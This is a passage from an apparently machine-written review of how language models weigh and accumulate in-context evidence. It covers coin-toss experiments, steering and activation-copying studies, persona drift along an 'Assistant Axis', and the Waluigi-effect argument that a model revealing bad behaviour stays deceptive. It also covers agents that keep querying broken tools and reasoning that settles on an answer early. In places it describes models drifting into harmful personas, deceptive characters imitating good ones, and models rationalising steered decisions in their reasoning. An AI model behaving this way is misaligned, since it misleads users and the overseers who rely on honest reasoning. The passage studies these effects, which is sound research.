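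new prediction = c + a × π + S × κ

where a measures how much the old evidence still matters and S measures how much the new evidence matters. The weight is 16 × a/S.

For a Bayesian learner with 64 old observations, a is 64/82, or 0.78, and S is 16/82, or 0.20. The 82 consists of the 64 old tosses, the 16 new ones and 2 for the learner's starting belief. The weight is exactly 64. A model with a at 0.5 and S at 0.35 would give the same 64 observations the weight of only 23. Because the weight is a ratio, it doesn't change if a model's probabilities are all too cautious.

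The researchers presented the old evidence either as a record of every toss or as a summary giving the number of heads and tails. Both contain the same information about the coin, so both should have a weight of 64. The ranges below cover different models and two questions about the coin, one asking for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses and the other for the probability that the next toss is heads. For two of the three models, the reasoning results in the second row used only the next-toss question.

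| Models | Weight of a 64-toss record | Weight of a 64-toss summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine open-weight models, direct answers | 20 to 53 | 9 to 151 |
| Three of the nine, after written reasoning | 58 to 67 | 58 to 67 |
| GPT-6 Sol, reasoning off | 67 to 72 | 39 to 49 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, reasoning off | 58 to 59 | 59 to 64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, lowest reasoning setting | 66 | 66 |

The nine open-weight models had between 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, and the larger ones did no better. The weights were off by an average factor of 2.1 in the six models with up to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 in the three largest.

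The weight also depended on details that would not affect a stored total. Qwen3.5-397B treated the same summary as worth 9 observations when asked about the next 100 tosses, and 25 when asked about the next toss. In Llama-3.1-8B, 16 new tosses changed the prediction for the next outcome when they were on a separate line labelled as new observations, but had no effect when added to the end of the existing record.

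Written reasoning largely solved the problem because the models wrote down the old and new counts and added them. The written counts served as the running total, and the models' answers followed them even when they were wrong. In 183 cases, a counting mistake by Qwen3.8-27B should have changed its answer, and the answer matched the mistaken count in 179 of them.

The proprietary models did better than the open ones. Gemini 4 Argon came close to the right weight with reasoning switched off, although it still used some reasoning tokens on 5% of prompts. So a model can weight evidence well when it answers directly. But Li and colleagues could see only these models' replies, which don't show whether the models stored a total or recomputed one accurately.

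### Hiding, copying and installing evidence

Li and colleagues also intervened inside the open models. In Llama-3.1-8B, they let the network process a record of 64 tosses normally, then blocked all later text, including the question, from attending to the first 48. The network had already processed the last 16 tosses with access to the earlier ones, so a running total stored at those last 16 positions would still have been available.

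The record's weight fell from 14.4 observations to 4.2, and its influence on the current prediction fell to about a third. A complete record of only 16 tosses had a weight of 6.6, so the last 16 tosses seem to have carried little or nothing forward from the first 48. Li and colleagues conclude that the models keep no count of the evidence and recompute its weight from the text, though they note that this test can't rule out a store that holds weight separately from content.

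They also tried to transfer a running total in Qwen3.8-27B by copying the internal states at the last four positions of a 64-toss record into an 8-toss record. The short record was then worth 1.8 observations, compared with 2.0 in a control condition and 21 for the real long record. Adding the average difference between the states for long and short records didn't transfer the total either.

A third experiment used steering to install a belief without evidence. The researchers added a vector once, to the states at the end of a record of 16 tosses, so that the model predicted as if the record had contained more heads or more tails. They then supplied 16 new tosses. In Llama-3.1-8B, at most 12% of the installed difference remained, compared with 42% of the difference between real records. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 24% and 43%. The installed belief persisted when a passage of the same length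 about a town library replaced the new tosses, so the new evidence had removed it, not the extra text. If the network rereads the text, a belief that no tosses support should fade in this way.

Bigelow and colleagues, by contrast, kept their steering on throughout the prompt, and it acted as a lasting shift in the log-odds. Li and colleagues also got a lasting shift when they kept their vector in place.

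Qwen3.8-27B was an exception, retaining 34% to 61% of the installed difference, compared with 29% from real records. Three-quarters of its layers carry a recurrent state from token to token, which could preserve a belief without any supporting text. But the model is also newer and larger than the other two, so the recurrent layers may not be the reason. Even this model showed no sign of storing a total in its states at the end of a long record, since copying them didn't transfer the record's weight.

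### Evidence for a stored count

Other experiments have found internal counts. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models strings of identical items separated by commas or other marks and asked how many items there were. Models usually counted exactly up to some length and then failed abruptly, at a median of 50 items and at most 627.

Linear probes, which estimate a quantity from a weighted sum of the numbers in a state, recovered the count at every depth tested in six open-weight models. In early layers the rounded estimate was exactly right 69% to 96% of the time. But in a string of identical items the count rises in step with position, so the probes may have detected position instead. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) acknowledges a similar complication. It used probes to look for a running count in written reasoning,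 where each new item also makes the text longer. Although text length could have helped them, these probes identified the right number only 15% to 34% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 10% by chance.

Dai and Fan therefore tested whether the models used the count. Changing the value that the probe read at the final token had almost no effect on the answer. Shifting that value in the middle layers, at the positions of all the items, changed the answer in three of the six models. When they replaced the states of the last few items with those from another sequence, the other sequence's count carried over into the answer. The same kind of transfer failed with coin tosses.

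The tasks differ enough that both results could be right. A count of identical items is closely related to position, which a transformer represents anyway, but a tally of heads against tails requires the network to track what each item was. The researchers also copied states in different layers and models, so the task may not be the only reason the results disagree.

The results also differ on whether reasoning helps. Dai and Fan tested 77 models that can answer with or without reasoning, and found that reasoning didn't change the median length at which counting failed. They argue that a written note helps only if the model can match it to a place in the text, and that identical items provide no landmarks for doing so. The letter task had landmarks because each letter came with a step number. Coin records have fewer, which may be why the models Li and colleagues tested often miscounted 64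 tosses even when they reasoned.

### A model trained to use Bayes' rule

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* makes the clearest attempt to compare the two methods. It examines versions of Gemma-2 9B that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, then learns which one the user prefers. The user's preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price stay the same, so each choice is evidence about the next, and keeping track of beliefs about those preferences is useful. One version had learned to imitate a program that applies Bayes' rule, and another had learned from the users' actual choices.

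In the final round, the version trained on Bayes' rule agreed with the program 84% of the time and the other version 69%, compared with 33% for guessing. Changing the order of the first four rounds made no significant difference to either, as expected if they were adding up evidence. Five rounds are also few enough that a 42-layer network could pass a belief from one round to the next.

Linear probes found three quantities from Bayes' rule in the network's states: the belief before the latest choice, the size of the update and the belief afterwards. All three became readable between layers 15 and 25, and more clearly in the version trained on Bayes' rule. The researchers then blended in states typical of a user with a particular preference, such as a liking for short flights, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should. The version trained on Bayes' rule scored 77% and the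 other version scored 52%. A model that never changed its answer would score 50%.

The change worked only when the researchers applied it to many tokens and several layers, so the belief isn't a single number stored in one place. A probe could still read the belief in the upper layers, but changing it there no longer affected the recommendation. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the network is still using the information.

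The researchers blocked some of the attention between rounds to compare step-by-step updating with gathering all the evidence at once. A sequential mask let each recommendation attend only to the feedback from the round before, so earlier evidence could reach the final round only if the network had passed it along. An all-at-once mask let the final recommendation attend to every earlier round, but prevented the intermediate rounds from using one another's feedback.

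| Attention in the version trained on Bayes' rule | Agreement with Bayes' rule |
| --- | --- |
| Normal | 84% |
| All-at-once mask | 68% |
| Sequential mask | 56% |
| Random mask that blocks as many tokens | 28% to 38% |

The network performed better without step-by-step updating than without direct access to the earlier rounds. With either mask, it did better than guessing but worse than normal, so it probably uses some of each method. Part of the loss could also be because the network wasn't trained with the masks. Blocking direct access also did more damage in versions based on Llama and Qwen, but the difference was smaller. These results lean towards recomputation, even in a model trained specifically to update its beliefs, but they don't rule out some stored belief.

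### Adding up without a stored total

When models answer directly, most of this evidence counts against a stored tally of observations. It is still compatible with an additive law, because the log-odds equal b plus the sum over the examples even if the network adds them all up again at each question.

Recomputation changes what the discount exponent d might mean. If the discount comes from attention spreading more thinly as the prompt grows, rather than from forgetting, its size could depend on the layout or the question, as the weights did with the coins.

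It may also differ between models. When Li and colleagues measured weight through predictions of the next toss, a record's weight in Llama-3.1-8B hardly grew once the record passed 32 tosses, much as it would under a cap on attention. In Qwen3-8B, the weight stayed between 3 and 7 observations at every record length. In Qwen3.8-27B, it remained about a third of the record's length from 8 tosses to 64, with no sign of levelling off. These differences make it unlikely that one exponent describes all three models.

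Recognising a persona may work differently from counting letters or coins. Information about what kind of person is speaking helps a network predict nearly every token, so training favours keeping that information up to date. Whether E has appeared more often than H rarely matters for prediction. Networks can learn to keep a count when it helps prediction, though. Xue and colleagues cite a study by Gurnee and others of a commercial model that tracks the number of characters in a line to predict where the line will break.

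Li and colleagues also point to earlier work in which the state at the end of a prompt identifies the task the examples demonstrate. A network might store a persona the same way, recording which persona it is but not how many examples support it. Running their masking experiment on the persona questions could test this.

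## Does a language model ever commit, or can later evidence turn it back?

A network could stop responding to new examples once it has flipped, whether it stores a total or adds up the evidence afresh. This is the claim of commitment, the strongest of the three claims about accumulation. It predicts that early evidence should influence a choice more than late evidence.

Kiani, Hanks and Shadlen (2008), in *Bounded Integration in Parietal Cortex Underlies Decisions*, tested this prediction on monkeys watching moving dots. A computer set the viewing time, from 80 to 1,500 milliseconds, and the monkeys had to wait for a signal before answering. Up to about 420 milliseconds, their accuracy improved with viewing time roughly as perfect accumulation predicts. After that, extra time helped less. Psychologists had usually attributed this kind of slowdown to a leak, in which old evidence fades. A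 bound would also explain it, because a monkey that had already decided would ignore the rest of the display.

The researchers added a weak 200-millisecond pulse of extra motion at a random moment in each of about 18,000 trials with one monkey. Early pulses should have more influence if there is a bound, and late pulses should if there is a leak. In trials of 700 milliseconds or longer, early pulses shifted the monkey's choices, while pulses in the later half of the range of pulse times had no detectable effect. The monkey seems to have committed before the display ended, even though it couldn't answer until then. A process that amplifies an early lead would give a similar result, so the experiment doesn't prove that the bound is a fixed number.

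### Fifty examples one way, then twenty the other

The same test works for examples in a prompt. Suppose a behaviour starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 (log-odds of −6.9), each supporting example adds 1 to the log-odds, and each opposing example subtracts 1. A perfect accumulator keeps all the evidence. A leaky one keeps 90% of its accumulated evidence at each step, but its starting log-odds don't decay. A bounded one permanently stops accumulating at about +10 or −10.

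| Type of accumulator | 50 supporting examples, then 20 opposing | 20 opposing examples, then 50 supporting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | +23.1, new behaviour | +23.1, new behaviour |
| Leaky | −14.5, trained behaviour | +3.0, new behaviour |
| Bounded | +10, new behaviour | −10, trained behaviour |

An experimenter would have to reverse the order or keep adding opposing examples to distinguish the perfect accumulator from the bounded one, because the first order alone would not separate them. After 50 supporting examples, the perfect accumulator returns to the trained behaviour at the 44th opposing example, the leaky one returns at the second, and the bounded one never does.

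But a quick return doesn't prove a leak. In the belief-dynamics formula with g = 1 and d = 0.5, 50 supporting examples raise the log-odds only to 0.2. If opposing examples subtract, a single one takes the log-odds back below zero. To test for commitment, an experimenter therefore needs to know how far above zero the log-odds were when the opposing examples began.

### When the evidence changes direction

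In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) tested base and chat versions of three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B) on sequences of 100 observations whose source changed at the 51st. In one task, a die that favoured one face began to favour another. In the other, numbers were scattered around an average that dropped from 2 to −2. The researchers recorded each model's prediction before every observation.

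They compared these predictions with a version of Bayes' rule that shrinks the old belief before each update. In log-odds, it is

new log-odds = f × old log-odds + log-likelihood ratio

The discount factor f is 1 for ordinary Bayesian updating and lower for a learner that forgets, which makes that learner a leaky accumulator. The best-fitting f was below 1 for every model on both tasks, and lower for chat versions than for base versions.

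The researchers don't report how many observations the models needed to recover, but under the formula, recovery depends strongly on f. Suppose 50 observations favour one hypothesis and all later ones favour the other equally strongly. The log-odds change sign after 51 contrary observations if f is 1, after 34 if it is 0.99, after 13 if it is 0.95 and after 7 if it is 0.9.

Low values of f rule out a learner that keeps its first conclusion whatever comes later, at least in these tasks. They are weaker evidence of a faulty memory, because a Bayesian learner who suspected that someone might swap the die would also give old rolls less weight. But recent letters also had the most influence in the letter-counting task, where forgetting could only do harm, so some of the discounting is probably real forgetting.

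Zhang, Yang and Wang also report that the gap between the models and the best-fitting filter was typically under 13% of the total error, the rest being the gap between the filter and the true probabilities. The models therefore resemble the filter more than the filter resembles the truth, which is a fairly easy test to pass. The researchers also sorted one model's internal states into two groups without giving the sorting program any information about the change, and the groups split almost exactly at the 51st observation. However, the change came at the midpoint of the sequence, so a quantity that only tracked position could also split there.

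The formula needs some modification to describe trained dispositions, because f also shrinks the starting log-odds. With f at 0.9, ten uninformative observations would move the log-odds from −6.9 to −2.4, raising the probability from 0.1% to 8%. A chat model would then lose its trained character in any long conversation.

### Drifting away from the default persona

Long conversations change some models' behaviour, but the effect depends heavily on the subject. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far three models moved from their default persona. They first recorded internal activity while the models played up to 275 characters, such as a ghost, a hermit or a consultant. They then subtracted the average activity for these characters from the activity of the ordinary assistant. This gave them a direction, the Assistant Axis, along which they could place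 any reply.

Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B stayed close to the default when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it when the user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The coding conversations count against the idea that the disposition fades with every turn, although requests for code may themselves be evidence that an assistant is speaking.

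Lu and colleagues tried to predict each reply's position on the axis from the user's latest message alone. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on its previous position. If so, a model that has drifted should move back when the user returns to an ordinary request.

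This is only indirect evidence against commitment, because messages in the same conversation resemble one another, so the latest message also contains information about the earlier ones. A better analysis would predict the new position from both the latest message and the previous position, and measure how much the previous position improves the prediction. Better still, an experimenter could ask a coding question after ten turns of emotional conversation, and compare the reply with the one the model gives when the whole conversation has been about code.

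Earlier turns can affect the next one. Lu and colleagues had models play a character in the first turn, then asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the model's default, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The character also mattered, since playing an angel and playing a demon moved a model about equally far, but playing a demon led to more harmful answers.

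The researchers also limited the drift by raising a model's activity to a typical value on the axis whenever it fell below that value. This reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned the model a malign persona, without lowering its scores on four tests of ability. In diffusion-model terms, this is a reflecting barrier, the opposite of an absorbing bound, because the process can't go past it but can still move back.

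### The argument that flips go only one way

According to a 2023 argument, a model that has turned bad should tend to stay bad. This is called the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. A good character would hardly ever behave badly, so a single bad reply is strong evidence that the character is deceptive. Good behaviour is only weak evidence that the character is good, because a deceptive character can imitate a good one.

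A bad reply can be much stronger evidence about a model's character than a good one. Suppose a good character behaves well in 99.9% of replies and a deceptive one in 90%. Each good reply adds ln(0.999/0.9), or about 0.104, to the log-odds that the character is good, while each bad reply subtracts ln(0.1/0.001), or about 4.605. It therefore takes 45 good replies to make up for one bad one.

A long conversation doesn't have to end with the deceptive character, because each good reply makes that character less likely. Some proponents concluded that any sufficiently long conversation would end that way, reasoning that the model could turn bad at any reply but could not turn back. Suppose, for example, that the deceptive character starts with a probability of 1% and is certain to misbehave eventually, while the good one never misbehaves. A model that samples its replies from this mixture will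 misbehave in at most 1% of conversations, however long they last. If the deceptive character misbehaves in 10% of its replies, its probability falls to 0.12% after 20 good replies.

By the martingale property, text that a Bayesian model generates for itself doesn't change its beliefs on average. Real models violate this property, so they could still drift towards bad behaviour. But the drift would come from their departures from Bayes' rule, and the asymmetry between good and bad replies would not be enough to cause it.

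Whether a flip is permanent depends on how the good character is defined. If that character could never have given the bad reply, Bayes' rule sets its probability to zero. This is an absorbing bound, because no later evidence can raise the probability again. If there is a small chance that a good character was joking, playing a part or making a mistake, the flip is reversible and may even be easy to reverse. A deceptive character has less reason to pretend once it has revealed itself. If it then behaves well in only 20% of replies, each good reply adds 1.6 to the log-odds of the good character, and three good replies outweigh the bad one.

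Forgetting also makes recovery faster. If the accumulated evidence loses 10% of its value with each reply, the good replies outweigh the bad one after 17 turns instead of 45, because the bad reply's influence fades. A short context window could prevent recovery if the bad character kept misbehaving, since the window would always contain a recent bad reply but never enough good ones to outweigh it.

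The original evidence for permanent flips was anecdotal. In published conversations, Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned rude and did not become polite again. But other users found that when someone got ChatGPT to misbehave, it often returned to its usual manner at the next request.

When Afonin and colleagues mixed true and false answers in a later experiment, the false ones apparently counted for more, which supports the asymmetry. But a single safe example after many harmful ones substantially reduced harmful replies, which is hard to reconcile with a state that a model can't leave. The Assistant Axis results also suggest that the latest message matters more than an earlier lapse.

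### Gathering evidence and using it

In the experiments so far, the model is given its evidence. In Wald's test, the decider chooses when to stop collecting evidence, and in many real tasks it also chooses what to collect. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, studied choosing evidence separately from using it. In each game, one of four buttons showed red 90% of the time and green otherwise, while the other three showed each colour half the time. The player pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then named the biased one. Up to three buttons were unavailable in any round.

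A red result from a button adds ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, to the log-odds that that button, rather than a given other button, is the biased one. A green result subtracts ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.61. The best strategy is to press whichever available button is most likely to be biased, then name the most likely of the four at the end. A player who does this wins 67.8% of games. The 50 people in the study won about 61%, and the best language models did about as well.

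The researchers then asked how often each player would have won by drawing the best possible conclusion from the results that player had collected. This divides the shortfall into losses from pressing the wrong buttons and losses from misusing the results.

| Players | Percentage points lost by pressing the wrong buttons | Percentage points lost by misusing the results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
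| Language models with extended reasoning | 5.1 | 2.9 |

Across the eight models tested at both low and high reasoning effort, more reasoning reduced losses from misusing the results by 10.9 points but losses from pressing the wrong buttons by only 3.0. The models did reason at length about which buttons to press. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, wrote more about that choice than about its final answer.

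Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a memory parameter that distinguishes players who accumulate evidence perfectly from "forgetful" players, who favour recent results, and "stubborn" ones, who favour early results. Successful players accumulated evidence almost perfectly, while weak models were often extremely forgetful or extremely stubborn. More reasoning usually moved a model towards perfect accumulation. The estimates are unreliable for models that played almost at random, because their choices contain little information about what they remembered.

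In one game, the evidence at first favoured button C, then shifted to button A around round 11. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b's internal activity moved from the pattern associated with C to the one associated with A, and settled there from round 14. At low effort, it stayed near the C pattern until the end. The fitted model accounts for this stubbornness, which looks like commitment, by giving less weight to each successive round, however strong the evidence is. A bound would reduce the weight only after the total evidence had reached a certain level, so games with weak early evidence should remain open for longer. The researchers present this game as an illustration, and they didn't alter the internal activity to test whether it controlled the answer.

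### Stopping when the evidence says stop

The button game sets the number of rounds, so it can't show when a model would choose to stop. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave models that choice. Their agents (models that can use tools) answered factual questions using a search tool, with a limit of eight actions. In some runs the tool failed by returning passages about something else, and it either recovered after one to three failures or never recovered.

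An agent should become more willing to give up on a tool as useless results accumulate. Suppose a working tool returns a useless result half the time and a broken one always does. Each useless result then adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the log-odds that the tool is broken. Starting from even odds, the log-odds cross Wald's bound for 5% error rates, 2.94, at the fifth useless result in a row.

The agents called a broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time when the researchers asked about each result on a separate copy of the conversation. But after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to answer at most 7% of questions. Most kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped at that point on only one of 284 questions, although it got 114 of them right when the researchers made it answer.

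The agents' estimates of their own chances don't explain this. On one measure, Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where it had rated answering immediately as the better option.

To find out what stopping depended on, the researchers compared agents at the same step, some of which had seen only useless results and some of which had already seen a useful one. An agent that added up its judgments would stop more often after only useless results, while one that just counted steps would stop equally often in both cases. All four open-weight models stopped less often after only useless results, by 2 to 11 percentage points, perhaps because a useful result gave them something to answer with.

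When the agents were told how many actions they had, the smaller models did answer, but mostly on the last action. When the researchers doubled the limit from 8 to 16, the typical answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Showing the agents a running count of their useless judgments didn't make them use that count to decide when to stop, either. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that, without help, based its stopping partly on the evidence.

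Reasoning before each action made Qwen3-32B stop much sooner, but again without regard to the evidence. With a broken tool, it answered from memory on 97% of questions, compared with 11% without reasoning. When the tool would have recovered after two failures, it answered before seeing a real result 47% of the time. Reasoning helped models use evidence in the button game, but here it didn't give them a stopping rule.

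The researchers used software to impose a stopping rule that allowed only a final answer after five "useless" judgments in a row. Average success rose by 3 to 10 percentage points in the four open-weight models and Claude Haiku 4.5, and doubling the limit on actions no longer delayed the answer. Without the rule, most of the agents showed no sign of a bound, unlike the monkeys that reported when they had decided. But the agents' task differed from the monkeys' because the evidence concerned whether to trust the tool. A model could follow a bound when weighing possible answers even if it doesn't follow one when deciding to abandon a search.

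### When reasoning settles on an answer

Researchers can also look for a bound in a model's written reasoning by interrupting it at any sentence and asking for an answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* with three reasoning models on mathematics, logic and science problems. The models' confidence usually jumped in a single sentence. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to one set of mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

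The researchers call this sentence the commitment boundary. It came 13% to 23% of the way through a Gemma 4 model's reasoning and 43% to 68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's. The reasoning after the boundary often included doubts about the answer or rechecks of it, but confidence never fell back below the midpoint between its starting and final levels.

Some of the sharpness would appear even without a bound, because confidence is measured as a probability. If each sentence added 3 to the log-odds, the probability could go from 1% to 18%, then 82%, then 99%, and the largest jump would be 3.7 times the next largest. A sharp jump can also occur without a bound when one sentence in a calculation, such as the line that works out the result, provides far more evidence than the rest.

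Another experiment comes closer to testing whether later evidence can still affect the answer. The researchers changed some numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics problems, either before or after the boundary, and asked for the answer again.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged when the errors came before the boundary | Answer unchanged when the errors came after it |
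| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Text after the boundary clearly mattered less, as it would if the model had committed to an answer there. But when the errors came after the boundary, the intact solution was still in the prompt, and a model that weighed all the text equally might also have used it over a garbled recheck. When the errors came before the boundary, the researchers removed the rest of the reasoning, so the model had no chance to correct itself. Changing half the numbers after the boundary also changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the decision was not fully final at that point. A stronger test would insert a convincing argument for a different answer after the boundary.

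Scalena and colleagues also located each boundary in hindsight and excluded problems that the model could solve without reasoning or on which its confidence rose too little. These choices make sense for studying how reasoning helps, but they favour solutions with a clear jump in confidence.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, found that Qwen3-4B's answer changed during reasoning on only 32% of questions. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. But a long stretch without a change can occur without commitment. In a long series of fair coin tosses, where nothing stops the count, the same side leads throughout the second half about half the time.

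On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the models' answers also switched and then switched back within a few sentences, about three times per piece of reasoning. Datta and colleagues treat these brief reversals as noise and smooth them out before identifying real changes of answer. But the reversals matter for a test of commitment, because a model that had reached an absorbing bound could not reverse even briefly. They could still be compatible with a bound if they all happened before the model reached it, while two answers were nearly tied.

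Models seem to settle on an answer sooner when the question is easy, as they should if stronger evidence accumulates faster. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes could read the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS from the models' internal activity early in their reasoning on a general-knowledge test. On graduate-level science questions, the answers became readable more gradually.

Some decisions seem nearly settled before any reasoning begins. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict from a model's internal activity, before it had written a word, whether it would use a tool. Steering that activity reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The model then often justified the new decision in its written reasoning. An accumulator that starts close to a bound would behave this way, but so would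 one without bounds if the reasoning added little new evidence.

*Why2Speak* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a model that had to choose between acting and abstaining. Through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, probes predicted the decision no better than the text alone did, scoring 0.64 to 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the end of the reasoning, the score jumped to 0.976. The decision may have formed that late, but a probe at the end can also pick up a conclusion the model has just written down.
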